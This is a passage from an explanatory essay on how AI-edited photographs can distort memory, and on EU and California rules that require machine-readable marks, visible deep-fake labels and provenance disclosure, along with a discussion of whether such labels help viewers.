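Memory is also an unreliable check on an edited photograph, because the photograph can change the memory. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. In one, a person makes a holiday picture more cheerful, forgets the edit, and years later remembers a happier day. In the other, a phone automatically removes bystanders from a picture of a crime scene without keeping the original, and a witness who later looks at the picture remembers the scene without them.

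In one experiment, 200 people looked at original images and then did an unrelated task. Next, one group of 50 saw the same images again, while three other groups of 50 saw AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos based on the originals, or AI-generated videos based on the edited versions. People who saw edited images later reported more false memories than those who saw the originals again. Videos based on the edited images had the strongest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false memories as the unedited images and raising confidence in those memories by 19%.

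A laboratory task with other people's pictures differs from remembering one's own wedding. People have many other sources for what happened at their wedding, but they also look at the photographs far more often. The experiment compared kinds of picture and didn't test labels, so it can't show whether a label prevents the false memory.

A label that appears only when the owner makes the edit probably wouldn't help much in the first scenario, because the trouble begins after she has forgotten the edit. A record inside the file could remind her ten years later, if her photo app displays it. Keeping the original next to the edited version would be better still, because she could see what had changed.

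### The rules in Europe

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to add a machine-readable mark to images their systems generate or substantially alter, and to provide a way to detect it. Organisations and people who use AI professionally must visibly label deep fakes. Someone who posts a generated picture in a personal capacity does not have to label it, but the file should still contain the hidden mark.

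These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the hidden marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The Act defines a deep fake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. The man's invented street would count if a business presented it as real, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Content can be a deep fake even if nobody intended to deceive. People must be able to notice the label without a special tool, so a hidden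 watermark is not enough.

Under the guidelines, whether an edited photograph needs a mark depends on whether the edit changes its meaning. Cropping, small colour corrections and red-eye removal need no mark. Replacing a face requires one, as does removing a person or object if this changes what the picture means. Changing the background of a news photograph can make it a deep fake, even where the same change to an advertisement would not.

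The exemption for sharpening is less convincing. The European Commission lists "sharpening for enhanced clarity" among the minor edits that need no mark, as long as the meaning stays the same. But when AI sharpened the frame of Alex Pretti with a phone in his hand, some viewers saw a weapon. The editing software could not have detected this change in meaning, because it could not identify what he was holding. To catch such cases, a provider would have to mark every picture in which its software invents detail, which is more than the guidelines seem to require.

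A code of practice explains how companies can comply. The European Commission announced the final text on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The code offers an optional EU icon in three variants (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

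The code combines several marking techniques because its drafters decided that no single one was good enough, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reported of the first draft. Signatories must also keep existing marks when their AI systems transform a picture, as far as is technically possible. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, adds that signatories' terms of use must forbid people to remove the marks on purpose. However, the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks, so a record that survives editing could still disappear when the picture is uploaded.

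### The rules in California

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day as the European rules. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the shared date as part of a coordinated effort. Eight weeks later, on 30 September 2026, the state rewrote the act. The new law, SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026), requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to put a hidden disclosure in the images the system creates or alters, where technically feasible. The earlier version applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users.

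The disclosure must state the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the picture. This last item is new, and it is the one viewers of an edited photograph need most. Providers must also offer a free tool for reading the disclosure. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

SB 1000 exempts "minor modification", which includes sharpening, scaling, and changes to brightness or colour. Unlike the European guidelines, it doesn't consider whether the edit changes the image's meaning. The exemption is presumably meant for ordinary photo adjustments, but a company could argue that enlarging a 20-pixel face with an image generator is only scaling. If a court agreed, an investigator could receive the face with no disclosure that AI was used.

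The law also removed a requirement to offer users a visible label. The hidden disclosure remains compulsory, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, which may explain the change. California therefore relies on other software to show users the hidden data.

From 1 January 2027, a companion law, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), gives that task to large platforms. They must detect provenance data that follows recognised standards, show users whether it identifies a picture as AI-made, substantially altered or captured by a camera, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. Compliance would fix the failure that The Washington Post found, at least for files that still have their records when they reach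 the platform.

Rules for camera makers take effect on 1 January 2028, according to TechInformed. An analysis by the California Legislature describes the plan as having generators disclose that their content is "fake" and cameras disclose that theirs is "real". The woman's photograph doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a camera recorded the pedestrians and a generator supplied the kerb. Her file may carry both disclosures, and both would be correct. A platform that labelled the photograph only "real" or only "fake" would mislead people.

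### How much disclosure can do

Supporters of disclosure argue that it should be the main safeguard because people can't reliably see whether AI made or edited a picture. SB 1000 describes the ability to verify a picture's origin as "paramount to combating misinformation and disinformation". The results from *CannyEdit* support this argument, since even experienced viewers could not pick out its best edits. Teaching people to look harder won't solve that, and it is easier to regulate companies than to educate every adult.

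The opposing view is that labels fail when the public doesn't understand them. The best evidence for it here is the survey of more than 1,300 people, in which people used accurate labels to judge the truth of claims that the labels were not about.

The European rules depend on the public knowing to check pictures. Providers must give people information about hidden marks no later than their first exposure to the content, but the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone wants to verify a picture and opens a detection tool. A person who never thinks of checking gets no information from the hidden mark. A professional's deep fake should also carry a visible label, but a picture that a private user has made and posted may not have one.

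Disclosure can tell people where a picture came from better than teaching can, because even a well-informed viewer can't determine that from the pixels. But the survey gives good reason to teach people that a claim can be true when its picture has an AI label and false when it doesn't. Whether a sentence or two of explanation would correct people's mistakes about labels hasn't been tested. The researchers could test this by giving the explanation to a random half of the participants in a label experiment and including enough old photographs with false captions to identify people who trust any unlabeled picture.
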